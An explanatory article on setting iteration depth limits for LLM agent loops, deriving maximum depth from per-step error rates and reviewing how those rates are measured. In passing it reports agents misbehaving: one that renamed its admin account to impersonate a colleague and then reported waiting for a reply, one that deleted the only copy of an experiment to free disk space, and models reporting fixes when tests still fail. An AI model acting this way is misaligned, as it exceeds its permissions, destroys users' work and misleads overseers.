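# Iteration depth limits for LLM agent loops

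## What is an agent loop, and what does a depth limit stop?

A large language model (LLM) takes text as input and produces text. An LLM agent is a program that uses an LLM to carry out a task in stages. The program sends the model the task, and the model's output names an action, such as reading a file or running a command. The program performs the action and adds the result to the model's next input. This cycle is the agent loop. The software around the model, called the harness, builds the model's input, runs the tools and determines whether to continue. An iteration, or step, is one model call together with the actions it triggers. A depth limit is the maximum number of iterations the harness allows in one run.

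Developers set depth limits partly because an agent loop has no built-in end. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes a case in the software project bisheng, where the code calls the model, checks whether the output requests a tool, runs a web search, appends the result to the message history and calls the model again. Only the model's output determines whether the loop repeats, so if the model keeps requesting searches, the program keeps running and the bill keeps growing. Capping the number of iterations prevents this, and almost any cap will work. Choosing the cap is harder when errors matter, because every model call can go wrong and a longer run contains more calls.

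### One run of a coding agent

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the documentation of a library for building agents, gives an example in which a user asks a coding agent to fix the failing tests in the code file `auth.ts`. The harness sends the model this request along with standing instructions and a description of the available tools.

1. The model requests a run of the project's tests. The harness runs them and returns the output, which shows three failures.
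2. The model requests the contents of `auth.ts` and of the matching test file, and the harness returns both.
3. The model requests an edit to `auth.ts` and another run of the tests. All three now pass.
4. The model produces a sentence reporting the fix and requests no tool. The harness ends the loop and hands the sentence to the user.

The run stops at the fourth iteration because the output contains no tool request. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same rule in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The loop continues when the model's response is a tool request and ends when it is a message to the user. The rule doesn't check the work, so the loop would also have ended if the tests had still failed in the third iteration and the model had reported a fix anyway.

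The input also grows. In Codex, the harness appends each tool result to the previous input, so each new input begins with an exact copy of the last one. A wrong conclusion the model writes in iteration two is therefore still in its input at iteration twenty. But when the text nears the size of the context window, the most text the model can process in one call, both Codex and Anthropic's library compact the history by replacing older messages with a shorter substitute. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost.

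### What a limit can count

The example run has four model calls but five tool calls: two test runs, two file reads and one edit. The gap can be much wider. TanStack's *maxIterations*, a programming library's reference page for its depth limit, states that the setting counts model turns and that one iteration can emit many parallel tool calls. The difference affects risk, because an agent that deletes ten files in one iteration uses only one unit of its depth limit. A developer who wants to cap actions needs a separate check before each tool call.

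The number of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, grows faster than the number of iterations. If each iteration adds *k* tokens of text, the *n*th call carries about *nk* tokens, and *N* calls together carry *kN*(*N*+1)/2. Ten iterations therefore send 55*k* tokens and twenty send 210*k*, nearly four times as many. Bolin acknowledges this quadratic growth in the data that Codex sends. Reusing the computation for the beginning of the input makes the cost of running the model grow roughly linearly, as long as the beginning is unchanged. Spending thus follows depth only loosely, so Anthropic's library offers a spending cap as well as a cap on turns.

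Clock time is the easiest quantity to enforce, but it is the least informative about what an agent did. *PAST-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for personal agents, ran several ready-made agents on the same model and kept each one's own loop. Hermes stopped at 50 iterations, nanobot at 30 and ZeroClaw at a recursion limit of 100, and each also had a 300-second timeout. Agent-Zero's only numerical limit was a 1,200-second timeout. Ranking these four by how much they allowed would require measuring how long an iteration takes in each.

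For many purposes, the most important thing to count is external changes, meaning changes to anything outside the agent's own state. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) discusses an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent had logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. In 98 actions over 22 minutes, it made two external changes, renaming the account and sending the misdirected message. A depth limit of 30 would have saved most of the wasted calls but would not have prevented either change, because both happened before the agent started waiting.

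Sources also use the same words for different counts. The table applies five usages to the test-fixing run. The one that counts tool calls comes from *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026).

| Source | Word | What it counts | Test-fixing run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | turn | one model call with its tool calls | 4, of which 3 count towards the limit |
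| TanStack | iteration | one model call | 4 |
| Badertdinov and Golubev | action | one attempted tool call | 5 |
| Bolin | turn | everything from the user's message to the reply | 1 |
| *PAST-Bench* | benchmark step | one complete run of an agent's own loop | 1 |

A "turn" in Codex may include hundreds of tool calls, so anyone copying a limit from one system to another first needs to check what each system counts.

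### The steps a task requires and the steps a run takes

Wang and colleagues distinguish a task's required horizon, the smallest number of steps in which a competent agent could do it, from its realised horizon, the number of steps a run actually takes. The realised horizon is usually longer. They note that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into eighty, though they offer this figure as an illustration, not a measurement. For example, if the coding agent's first edit leaves one test failing, the agent has to read the new output, edit again and rerun the tests, and each of these repairs can also go wrong.

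Badertdinov and Golubev compared agents on the same 110 Python tasks and found that average run length ranged from 12.8 tool calls (GPT-5.6 Sol in a generic harness) to 54.4 (Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, at a very high reasoning-effort setting). Those two agents differ in model, harness and effort, but effort alone accounts for a good part of the range, since Opus 4.8 in Claude Code averaged 31.3 calls at the lowest setting. Run length also depends on the harness. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) reports that SWE-agent, a research harness, usually took two to three times as many steps as OpenHands, another research harness.

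Not all of the surplus calls are errors. When Badertdinov and Golubev raised the effort setting for Opus 4.8, the agent used more than half of the extra calls to explore and read code. The number of calls after the last productive one (a successful change to the program or a passing test) fell by half a call.

Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, analysed 9,374 runs by 19 agents on 500 programming tasks. Every agent's failed runs were longer on average than its successful ones, by between 14 and 112 percent. But hard tasks produce both long runs and failures, so this difference doesn't show that cutting long runs off would help. When they compared different agents on the same task, the successful runs were longer, at 44.0 steps against 39.6. The agents that succeed are often better overall, and may also be more thorough, which could explain that result. Still, the comparison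 rules out treating length by itself as a sign of trouble. In one case, two agents on the same harness tackled a bug that needed a one-line fix. One solved it with a single edit in 37 steps, while the other took 36 steps, produced 28 syntax errors and failed.

A depth limit therefore has to allow for the steps an agent actually takes, which can exceed the number the task requires. A limit set at the required number would cut off every run that needed a retry, and many in which the agent took extra steps to check its work.

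### Three ways for a run to end

A run can end in correct completion, in a wrong or harmful result, or unfinished because something cut it off. The harness can easily detect that a run was cut off. Anthropic's library labels a run that hit the turn limit `error_max_turns` and returns no final text, though a developer can resume the session. The harness cannot tell a correct completion from a wrong or harmful result. The label `success` means that the model finished normally, so the correct fix and the false report of a fix both receive it. Telling them apart requires a check from outside the loop, such as a test suite that the agent did not write or a person who reads the code.

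The recorded result of a run may not show that it stopped before finishing. Wang and colleagues searched the logs of 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a system in which one agent directs several others. In 26 of them, a content filter at the model provider had stopped the directing agent, and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. A reader of the results would see a wrong answer rather than a crash. Benchmark scores can also hide whether a run gave a wrong answer or was cut off. *PAST-Bench*, for example, gives a timed-out run a score of zero and does not repeat it.

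A depth limit gives an agent fewer chances to produce wrong or harmful results, but it leaves more runs unfinished. With a limit of twenty, no run has more than twenty iterations in which to make a harmful edit, whatever the model outputs, but a run that needed twenty-five iterations to do the job properly ends unfinished. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how bad each outcome would be. In the test-fixing example, Anthropic notes that a limit of two would have stopped the agent before the edit. The user would have had no fix, but also no damage. If the limit stops an agent between an edit and its test, the file is left with a change that nobody has checked.

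Zhao, Li and colleagues annotated 1,184 failed runs of coding agents in *Failure as a Process* (2026), using seven models from 2025 in three harnesses. Half of the runs had made the decisive error, the one that settled the outcome, by step 7. Half had become unrecoverable by around step 12, and half had shown the first visible sign of trouble by around step 16. Human annotators assigned these labels after seeing the whole run, so "unrecoverable" means only that no recovery followed. Successful and failed runs together averaged about 35 steps. A limit of six steps would have prevented roughly half of the decisive errors, but it would also have stopped the average run before a fifth of it was done. For such agents, a limit mostly restricts what happens after an error and does much less to prevent the error.

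### Faults, errors, failures and one rule of probability

So far, "error" has covered several things that computer engineers separate into faults, errors and failures. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, set out these terms in 2004, and Wang and colleagues adapt them to agents. A fault is a candidate cause of an error, an error is a deviation in the system's state, and a failure is a violation of what the system was supposed to deliver. Suppose the coding agent reads a session timeout in `auth.ts` as minutes when the program uses seconds. The misreading is the fault, the wrong number it then writes into the file is the error, and the failure occurs if the user receives code that logs people out too soon. If a test exposes the wrong number and the agent corrects it, there has been an error but no failure. Laprie, in *Dependability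 and Resilience of Computing Systems*, describes a chain in which a failure can become the next fault, as the bad timeout would for any service that relied on the login code.

Zhao and colleagues use "error" slightly differently, to mean the problematic step itself, which makes errors easier to count. The per-step error rate is the probability that a given iteration makes an error of a specified kind. Whoever counts the errors has to specify the kind, because a rate that combines mistyped commands the agent soon retries with deleted databases predicts neither wasted time nor damage.

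Two events are independent if one happening doesn't change the probability of the other. The probability that several independent events all happen is the product of their separate probabilities. If each of the four iterations in the test-fixing run independently avoids error with probability 0.99, all four avoid it with probability 0.99⁴, or about 0.961. The formula for a maximum depth comes from this multiplication. But independence is a strong condition. If a misreading in the second iteration makes a bad edit in the third more likely, multiplying the four separate probabilities no longer gives the right answer.

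If each iteration carries a small chance of error, how many iterations can an operator allow before the risk of a failed run becomes unacceptable? Do real agents make errors in the way this calculation assumes?

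## How is a maximum depth derived from a failure target?

If an operator accepts one failed run in ten, and each iteration has a 1 percent chance of an error that ruins the run, the depth limit should be ten iterations. This assumes that the per-step error rate ε is the same at every iteration, that errors at different iterations are independent, and that a single error makes the run fail.

Under these assumptions, a run of N iterations succeeds only if all N avoid error, which by the multiplication rule has probability (1 − ε)^N. The run fails in every other case:

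P(failure by step N) = 1 − (1 − ε)^N

With ε at 1 percent, 9.6 percent of ten-step runs fail, 39.5 percent of fifty-step runs and 63.4 percent of hundred-step runs.

The failure target δ is the largest failure probability the operator accepts over a whole run. Meeting it requires 1 − (1 − ε)^N ≤ δ, which is the same as (1 − ε)^N ≥ 1 − δ. Taking logarithms of both sides gives N ln(1 − ε) ≥ ln(1 − δ). Since 1 − ε is less than one, its logarithm is negative, and dividing by it reverses the inequality. N can therefore be at most ln(1 − δ) / ln(1 − ε). Iterations come in whole numbers, so the maximum depth is this ratio rounded down:

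N_max = floor( ln(1 − δ) / ln(1 − ε) )

When x is small, ln(1 − x) is close to −x, so the ratio is close to δ/ε. For a target of 10 percent and an error rate of 0.1 percent, the shortcut gives 100 steps and the exact formula gives 105.

| Per-step error rate ε | N_max at δ = 1% | N_max at δ = 10% | N_max at δ = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 2 | 13 |
| 1% | 1 | 10 | 68 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 105 | 692 |
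| 0.01% | 100 | 1,053 | 6,931 |

The zero means that no loop meets the target, because even one iteration carries more risk than the operator accepts. The two entries of 10 show that depth depends almost entirely on the ratio of δ to ε. An operator who makes the agent ten times more reliable but also demands ten times fewer failed runs gets the same limit.

Often the task fixes the length, and the developer needs to know how reliable each step must be. Solving the same inequality for ε gives

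ε ≤ 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/N)

For a 100-step run to meet a 1 percent failure target, ε must be about 0.01 percent, or one fatal error in 10,000 steps. The coding-agent runs that Zhao and colleagues annotated averaged about 35 steps. At that length, the same target requires ε below 0.029 percent, or roughly one fatal error in 3,500 steps. If ε were 1 percent, about 30 percent of 35-step runs would fail.

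The target applies to one run, so an operator also has to consider the number of runs. At δ = 1 percent, a thousand runs a day may produce ten failures a day. Limiting the expected number to one a day requires δ = 0.1 percent, and a 100-step run then needs ε of about 0.001 percent.

### Where the formula comes from

Reliability engineers used this calculation long before language models. A series system is a machine that works only when every component works. Lusser's law, named after the German engineer Robert Lusser, holds that the reliability of a series system is the product of its components' reliabilities, provided they fail independently. A machine with 100 components, each 99 percent reliable, therefore works only 36.6 percent of the time. An agent loop fits this description if each iteration counts as a component. However, the independence assumption fits agents less well than machines,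 because a machine's parts can be physically separate while an agent's iterations share one model and one accumulating history.

Yann LeCun popularized the formula in the debate about language models. LLMs are autoregressive, meaning they produce one token at a time and compute each from the text so far. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a talk at MIT, LeCun (2023) argued that if each new token has probability e of taking the output outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. He concluded that autoregressive models "are doomed" and that only a major redesign could fix the problem.

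Accounts of the argument's origin differ. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) cites slides that LeCun showed at a New York University debate in March 2023. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) describes a 2022 position paper by LeCun as the argument's most-cited statement.

The MIT slide did not mention independence, and neither did the version LeCun showed in a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024). *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. LeCun added "assuming independence of errors" to the slide in *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI* (LeCun, 2025).

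In LeCun's tree, a sequence that leaves the correct part can never return, because a model adds tokens without deleting any. Errors are therefore permanent by definition, which narrows what counts as an error. Suppose a model writes a wrong sum, notices it and writes the right one. If the whole text counts as a correct answer, the sequence never left the correct part of the tree, and e should not include the wrong sum. A commenter on *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, a forum post disputing the argument, similarly objects that a model reasoning in writing can revise a wrong answer, so the chance of a wrong final answer can fall as the text gets longer. LeCun's formula can still hold if e counts only errors that the model never repairs. But e may then be far smaller than the rate at which the model writes something false, and the formula sets no lower limit on e.

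LeCun's e is also a rate per token, while a depth limit counts iterations, so e has to be converted before it is used in the depth formula. If an iteration produces m tokens, then under the same assumptions its failure rate is ε = 1 − (1 − e)^m. Miranda calculates that the chance of a fully correct text falls to one half after about 70 tokens when e is 1 percent, and after about 700 when e is 0.1 percent. At 0.1 percent per token, a 500-token iteration would fail 39 percent of the time. For that iteration to fail only 0.1 percent of the time, e has to be about two in a million.

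### Maloyan's three conditions

Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, a doctoral thesis on attacks against LLMs, states the assumptions most carefully. Its Proposition 2.32 concerns a chain of d agents in which each agent's output becomes the next agent's input. Every agent has probability V₁ of returning an incorrect result under attack. Maloyan sets three conditions:

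- Independence: whether one agent errs does not affect the probability that another does.
- Equal rates: every agent has the same error probability V₁.
- No compensation: the chain's result is incorrect if and only if at least one agent's result is incorrect.

The probability that the chain fails is then V_d = 1 − (1 − V₁)^d, which is the compounding formula with V₁ in place of ε and d in place of N. The proposition takes the depth as given, so to obtain a depth limit, an operator sets V_d ≤ δ and solves for d, which gives N_max again.

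The same algebra applies to a chain of agents and to one looping agent, whether an attacker or an ordinary mistake causes the errors. But the conditions are harder to satisfy in a loop. Maloyan warns that models of the same family often share systematic biases, which makes their errors correlated. In an agent loop, every step usually runs the same model, which also reads its own earlier output.

One of the two assumptions in the no-compensation condition is that any error ruins the result. Maloyan shows that without this assumption the formula still gives an upper bound, V_d ≤ 1 − (1 − V₁)^d. An agent that repairs some of its errors fails less often than the formula predicts, so a depth limit based on the formula is stricter than it needs to be.

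Maloyan's upper bound still needs the other claim, that the result is right if no step goes wrong. This claim fails for the runs that Wang and colleagues found were cut off by a content filter. If ε counts only the model's mistakes, it misses these failures, and the true failure probability could exceed the bound. One can either count such events in ε or reserve part of δ for them. If 2 percent of runs fail for reasons unrelated to the model, a 10 percent target leaves about 8 percent for the model's errors.

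### Why one version rounds up and the other rounds down

Sinha and colleagues' Proposition 1 starts from accuracy instead of error. It assumes that each step succeeds independently with a constant probability p and that the model never corrects itself. They use these assumptions only for an illustrative calculation, and their experiments go on to test whether step accuracy stays constant. A task of H steps succeeds with probability p^H. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate s and solving for H gives

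H_s = ceiling( ln(s) / ln(p) )

With p = 1 − ε and s = 1 − δ, this is the same ratio as in N_max, but Sinha and colleagues round it up. Their horizon length is the first step at which the average success rate drops below s, so it is normally one step more than a safe depth limit, which is the last length that meets the target.

When p = 0.99 and s = 0.9, the ratio is 10.48. Ten-step runs succeed 90.4 percent of the time and eleven-step runs 89.5 percent, so the horizon is 11 and the depth limit is 10. Confusing the two matters most when runs are short. At ε = 5 percent and δ = 10 percent, the limit is two steps and the horizon is three. If an operator used the horizon as the limit, 14.3 percent of runs would fail instead of 9.8 percent.

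The choice of success rate matters much more than the rounding. Sinha and colleagues use s = 0.5 by default, but an agent that fails half its runs is of little use to most operators. A model with p = 0.999 has a horizon of 693 steps at s = 0.5, but a maximum depth of 105 steps at δ = 10 percent and only 10 at δ = 1 percent. Under the formula's assumptions, an operator can convert a published 50 percent horizon into a rough depth limit by dividing it by about 6.6 for a 10 percent failure target or about 69 for a 1 percent target.

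### Small gains in accuracy, large gains in length

LeCun used the formula to argue that long outputs must fail, but Sinha and colleagues use it to show that small gains in step accuracy can greatly extend the horizon when accuracy is already high. When p is close to one, the 50 percent horizon is approximately ln 2 / (1 − p), or 0.69/ε. Raising step accuracy from 80 to 90 percent extends the horizon from 4 steps to 7, while raising it from 99 to 99.9 percent, a gain of less than one percentage point, extends it from 69 steps to 693.

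"The Illusion of Diminishing Returns" also calculates the step accuracy a model would need for its horizon to double in every period. Starting from a horizon of one step, where accuracy is 50 percent, the model would need accuracies of 70.7, 84.1, 91.7 and 95.8 percent to reach horizons of 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps. The gains shrink from 21 percentage points to 13, then 8, then 4. A benchmark of single-step questions would therefore show progress slowing down, the illusion in the paper's title, while the agent's feasible task length grew exponentially.

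A commenter quoted in *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* describes the same relationship as bad news, arguing that halving the error rate would be an outstanding achievement yet "merely doubles" the length of text a model can write coherently. Both descriptions are correct, since going from 99 to 99.5 percent accuracy adds only half a percentage point but halves the error rate. The two sides disagree about how hard the next halving will be. Feasible length grows exponentially with work if each halving takes the same amount of work, but only in proportion to work if each takes twice as much as the one before. The formula can't settle this because it doesn't include how much work each halving takes.

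Sinha and colleagues also derive that the extra length from a fixed gain in accuracy p grows with 1/(1 − p)², which rises very steeply as p approaches 1. But accuracy can't keep rising by the same amount, because at 99.9 percent a further gain of 0.1 percentage points would mean a model that never errs.

### Steps and tasks with different error rates

Steps in a real run are not equally risky. Reading a file can hardly damage anything, while editing one can. If step i has its own error rate ε_i and the steps are still independent, the probability of success is the product of the individual success probabilities, as Maloyan notes for chains of unlike agents:

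P(failure by step N) = 1 − (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂) … (1 − ε_N)

A hypothetical run of 20 steps has 18 reads, each with an error rate of 0.05 percent, and two edits, each with an error rate of 2 percent. Such a run fails 4.8 percent of the time, and the edits account for about four of those percentage points. Using the highest rate for every step is always safe, but here it gives a failure probability of 33 percent. With these numbers, a developer would reduce risk far more by capping edits than by capping iterations, because ten more reads would add only about half a percentage point of risk.

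Error rates also differ between tasks, so a limit based on the average can be too high for some of them. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have an ε of 0.01 percent and the other half have an ε of 0.19 percent. The average of 0.1 percent gives a limit of 105 steps for a 10 percent target. At that length, 9.6 percent of all runs fail, which meets the target, but the failure rate is 1 percent on the easy tasks and 18 percent on the hard ones. A user who brings only hard tasks gets almost twice the failure rate that the operator intended.

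### A limit that does not need independence

Independence looks like the most fragile assumption, but the depth limit hardly depends on it. For any two events A and B, the probability that at least one happens is P(A) + P(B) − P(both), which is at most P(A) + P(B). Repeating the argument for N events gives the union bound. The probability that at least one of them happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, however they depend on each other. For an agent run whose failures all come from counted errors,

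P(failure by step N) ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_N

If every rate is at most ε, the sum is at most Nε, so any N up to δ/ε meets the target. The shortcut from the start of the derivation is therefore a safe limit regardless of how the failures depend on one another.

Dependence between errors can greatly change the share of runs that fail. Suppose ε is 0.1 percent at each of 100 steps. If the same runs go wrong at every step, 0.1 percent of runs fail. In the worst case, no run has more than one error, and 10 percent fail. This could happen when each run contains at most one risky action, whose position varies from run to run. If errors are independent, 9.5 percent fail.

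Errors that cluster in the same runs therefore reduce the number of failed runs, as long as the error rate at each step stays the same. Maloyan shows that if errors are positively associated, the chain fails no more often than the independent formula predicts. For two agents, any positive correlation guarantees this, but for three or more, correlations between pairs do not determine whether the true failure rate is above or below the prediction. The union bound still holds in those cases.

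Dropping the independence assumption shortens the limit only slightly when the target is strict. The limit under independence is about (1 + δ/2) times δ/ε, so it is half a percent longer at δ = 1 percent and 5 percent longer at δ = 10 percent. With ε at 0.1 percent, a 10 percent target gives a limit of 105 steps with the assumption and 100 without it. The reduction is large only when the target is lax. At δ = 50 percent and the same ε, the limit drops from 692 steps to 500.

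Miranda writes that dropping any of the assumptions of constant rates, independence or permanent errors loosens the exponential curve, often dramatically. This is true for errors that a model can repair and for errors that cluster, but if the error rate rises during a run, more runs fail than the formula predicts. The union bound doesn't correct for this, because each term in its sum has to be the true error rate at that step. An ε measured over the first 20 steps therefore supports a limit of 100 only if the error rate is no higher in steps 21 to 100.

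### A separate rate for every step

A more general formula allows the rate to change. The hazard rate h_i is the probability of failing at step i, given no failure before it. To survive N steps, a run has to survive the first, then the second given that it survived the first, and so on. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives

P(failure by step N) = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h_N)

This looks like the product for unequal rates, but it doesn't require independence, because each h_i is conditional on how the run has gone so far. It is exact for every process in which a failed run stays failed. The compounding formula is the special case in which every h_i equals ε. LeCun's argument therefore requires a weaker assumption than the words added to the 2025 slide suggest. Errors don't have to be independent, as long as the chance of a first fatal error stays the same from token to token.

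The maximum depth is the largest N for which the probability of failure within N steps is at most the failure target δ. When the hazard rates are small, this is roughly the largest N for which the hazard rates of the first N steps add up to at most δ.

Even a slowly rising hazard can greatly reduce the maximum depth. If the hazard starts at 0.1 percent and increases by 0.01 percentage points with every step, it reaches only 0.46 percent by step 37. But the maximum depth for a 10 percent failure target is 37 steps, compared with 105 if the hazard stayed at 0.1 percent. If the operator measured only the first step and set the limit at 105, about 48 percent of runs of that length would fail. A falling hazard allows a longer run.

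This calculation counts only the first fatal error. Any errors it causes don't change the failure probability, because the run has already failed. Minor errors, which the run survives, shorten the maximum depth if they make a fatal error more likely later, because this raises the hazard at late steps.

The hazard formula cannot predict anything without the rates. Wang and colleagues define an agent's run in a way that allows its dynamics to change over time and depend on more than the current state, so there is no general reason to expect a constant hazard. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents for long tasks, lists as an open problem whether any general theory can predict reliability over long tasks.

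Without such a theory, an operator can still set a limit by assuming a maximum hazard for the unmeasured steps. Suppose measurements support a hazard of 0.1 percent per step through step 30, and the operator assumes it never exceeds 0.5 percent afterwards. The first 30 steps use 3 points of a 10 percent failure allowance. The remaining 7 points allow 14 more steps at 0.5 percent each, so the limit is 44. Extending the measured rate to the whole run would have given a limit of 100.

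## How can the per-step error rate be measured?

The same runs can give very different values of ε, depending on whether the operator counts mistakes the agent corrects, mistakes that ruin the task, or harm the agent does while completing the task. In the depth formula, ε must be the rate of the same event that the failure target δ refers to.

### Which errors count

Successful runs often contain errors. Zhao and colleagues found that 71 percent of successful coding-agent runs had recovered from at least one error. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that 6.3 percent of the segments in research agents' successful runs were errors.

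Including mistakes that the agent repairs in the error rate makes the depth formula's limit far too low. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 5 percent of its steps and repairs 19 out of 20 of those mistakes before they affect the result. For a 10 percent failure target, the 5 percent rate gives a maximum depth of 2 steps, while the 0.25 percent rate of unrepaired mistakes gives 42 steps.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition. A step counts as an error only if the agent commits to a decision rather than just reading something, the decision is wrong given the evidence available at the time, and it leads the task away from any path that could still solve it. A later step can still undo the damage, and 30.5 percent of runs with at least one error went on to solve the task. Even this definition therefore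 gives a higher error rate than counting only the errors that ruin a run.

A count based on task success has the opposite problem, because it misses harm. Rahman and colleagues describe a run in which an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The benchmark still scored the run as solved. Their audit of 2,518 runs flagged 65 unsafe actions, three quarters of them irreversible. At about 30 steps per run, that is roughly one unsafe action per 1,200 steps, though the two models that judged the actions often disagreed. An operator who wants to limit harm needs to measure this rate separately from task success.

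Some failed runs contain no step that made success impossible. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed failed runs of customer-service agents and looked for the first database change that made the correct result unreachable. They found one in 66 of 596 failures (11.1 percent). In the others, the agent stopped while the task was still possible. Operators can include these failures in the error rate if they count stopping too early as an error in the last iteration.

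The simplest measure is to search the tool results for error messages. *LiveClawBench* (2026) divides the number of matches by the number of tool calls and calls the result a lower bound, because the search misses semantic errors. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a command to enter a project folder failed silently at step 2. The agent then built a website in the wrong folder, and no error message appeared until step 23. A search would find that message but not the mistake that caused it. It would also count mistyped commands that the agent soon corrects, so the result can be higher or lower than the rate of errors that ruin the task.

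### Labelling individual steps

People can estimate ε by reading the runs and labeling every step. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports such labels for 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs. Five models attempted the same 200 tasks, which ranged from questions that need several lookups to customer-service conversations. A step is one message from the model, so replies to the user count as well as tool requests.

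Experts scored each step +1 if it was correct and advanced the task, 0 if it was reasonable but made little difference, and −1 if it was incorrect or harmful. For example, opening a plausible web address that turns out to be dead would score 0. Two experts labelled each run separately, agreed on 89.1 percent of steps and settled the rest by discussion.

The depth formula can't use the share of −1 labels as its error rate, because a single error can produce several of them. Once an agent makes an error, every later step that depends on it also gets −1, until the agent corrects the error or moves on to something unrelated. In the customer-service runs, 48 percent of the steps in failed runs and 8 percent of those in successful runs got −1, or roughly 30 percent overall. If each label marked an independent fatal error, only about 1 percent of runs would succeed at their average length of 14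 steps, but half of them did.

Counting only the first −1 in each run avoids this problem. Dividing the number of runs whose first error comes at step *i* by the number that reached step *i* without an error estimates the hazard of a first error at that step. This hazard is usually higher than the hazard of failure because the agent may recover from the error.

The estimate also depends on which step is labeled as the error. In 37 of 88 runs, Wang and colleagues traced the problem to a step before the one that previous annotators had marked as decisive. *AgentAtlas* (2026) labels the decision that caused an error, but notes that some models seem to pick the observation that revealed it. Labeling errors too late makes the error rate in the early part of a run look lower than it is.

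Expert labels are expensive, so Fan and colleagues tested whether 20 language models could replace the experts. The best, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview with its reasoning mode on, matched the experts on 81.6 percent of steps, but it identified the first error, or correctly reported that there was none, in only 65.8 percent of runs. On the longest quarter of runs in each dataset, the models' step accuracy fell by 4 to 13 percentage points and their accuracy on the first error fell by 11 to 22. Model labels are least reliable on the long runs that matter most for setting a depth limit. The two models whose mistakes Fan and colleagues analysed in detail also labelled too many steps as correct, which makes the estimate of ε too low and the depth limit too high.

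Rahman and colleagues tested six newer models on runs of up to 200 steps. The best model found the first mistake in 26.8 percent of failed software runs and 32.3 percent of failed computer-use runs. These scores exclude error-free runs, which Fan and colleagues include, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

High agreement can also be misleading when errors are rare. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), a model and human annotators agreed on 88.0 percent of decisions about whether an error was present. Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.538. Chance alone would therefore have produced about 74 percent agreement.

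When the true error rate is small, even a few false alarms can make the measured rate much too high. Suppose ε is 0.1 percent, and a judge catches every error but also flags 1 percent of correct steps. The measured rate will be about 1.1 percent, eleven times the true one. Experts who initially disagree about one step in nine are unlikely to measure a rate of 0.1 percent accurately.

A program can label steps almost perfectly when the right answer is known. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) uses the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, where a program can compute the correct move from every position. It estimates the error rate by running the model on a random sample of steps. Few of the tasks people give to agents have a known right answer for each step.

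### Inferring the rate from whole runs

An operator can avoid labelling steps by checking only whether each run succeeds. If a share S of runs succeed over n steps, the compounding formula gives S = (1 − ε)^n, and therefore

ε = 1 − S^(1/n)

Zhao and colleagues' agents succeeded in 610 of 1,794 runs, or 34 percent, with an average of about 35 steps. This gives a per-step error rate, ε, of 3.0 percent. The same calculation for Fan and colleagues' customer-service runs gives 4.7 percent, compared with the 30 percent of steps that were scored −1.

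This ε is the constant per-step error rate that would produce the observed success rate, so it predicts success at other lengths only if the actual error rate is the same at every step.

The calculation also assumes that all runs have the same length. Zhao and colleagues' failed runs averaged 42 steps, which implies an average of about 22 for the successful ones. The estimated ε is 2.5 percent if n is 42 and 4.8 percent if n is 22.

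Finally, the formula assumes that the tasks are about equally hard. Suppose an agent always solves half of its tasks and can never solve the other half. With 35-step runs, the formula gives an ε of 2 percent and predicts that doubling the run length will reduce success from 50 to 25 percent. But if the extra steps are easy, success stays at 50 percent, because run length didn't cause the failures.

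S must include every run that users would experience as a failure. Zhao and colleagues planned 5,040 runs, but 1,197 ended abnormally or never completed, mostly because of infrastructure or harness problems. Excluding these runs made sense for a study of agents' behaviour, but an operator who did the same would underestimate how often the whole system fails.

### How many clean runs a strict target needs

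If m independent trials produce no failures, the failure probability p may still be above zero. Its 95 percent upper bound is the largest p that would produce no failures at least 5 percent of the time. Solving (1 − p)^m = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/m), which is about 3/m because ln 0.05 is close to −3. This approximation is called the rule of three.

For a 100-step run to fail at most 1 percent of the time, the per-step error rate ε must be no more than about 0.01 percent. To show this with 95 percent confidence by testing individual steps, an operator needs about 30,000 steps without an error, by the rule of three. An operator who tests whole runs needs 299 runs without a failure, because 299 is the smallest m for which 0.99^m is at most 0.05. At 100 steps each, those runs total 29,900 steps.

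The totals are nearly the same because, if steps are independent, one clean run provides the same evidence as 100 clean steps. But the whole-run test doesn't need that assumption. It records only how each run ended, so it remains valid if errors cluster, the hazard rises or the agent repairs its mistakes. The runs must still be independent of one another and similar to those the agent will face in use. The whole-run test also requires checking 299 results instead of 30,000 steps.

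| Failure target δ | Clean runs needed | Total steps at 100 per run |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 2,900 |
| 1% | 299 | 29,900 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 299,500 |

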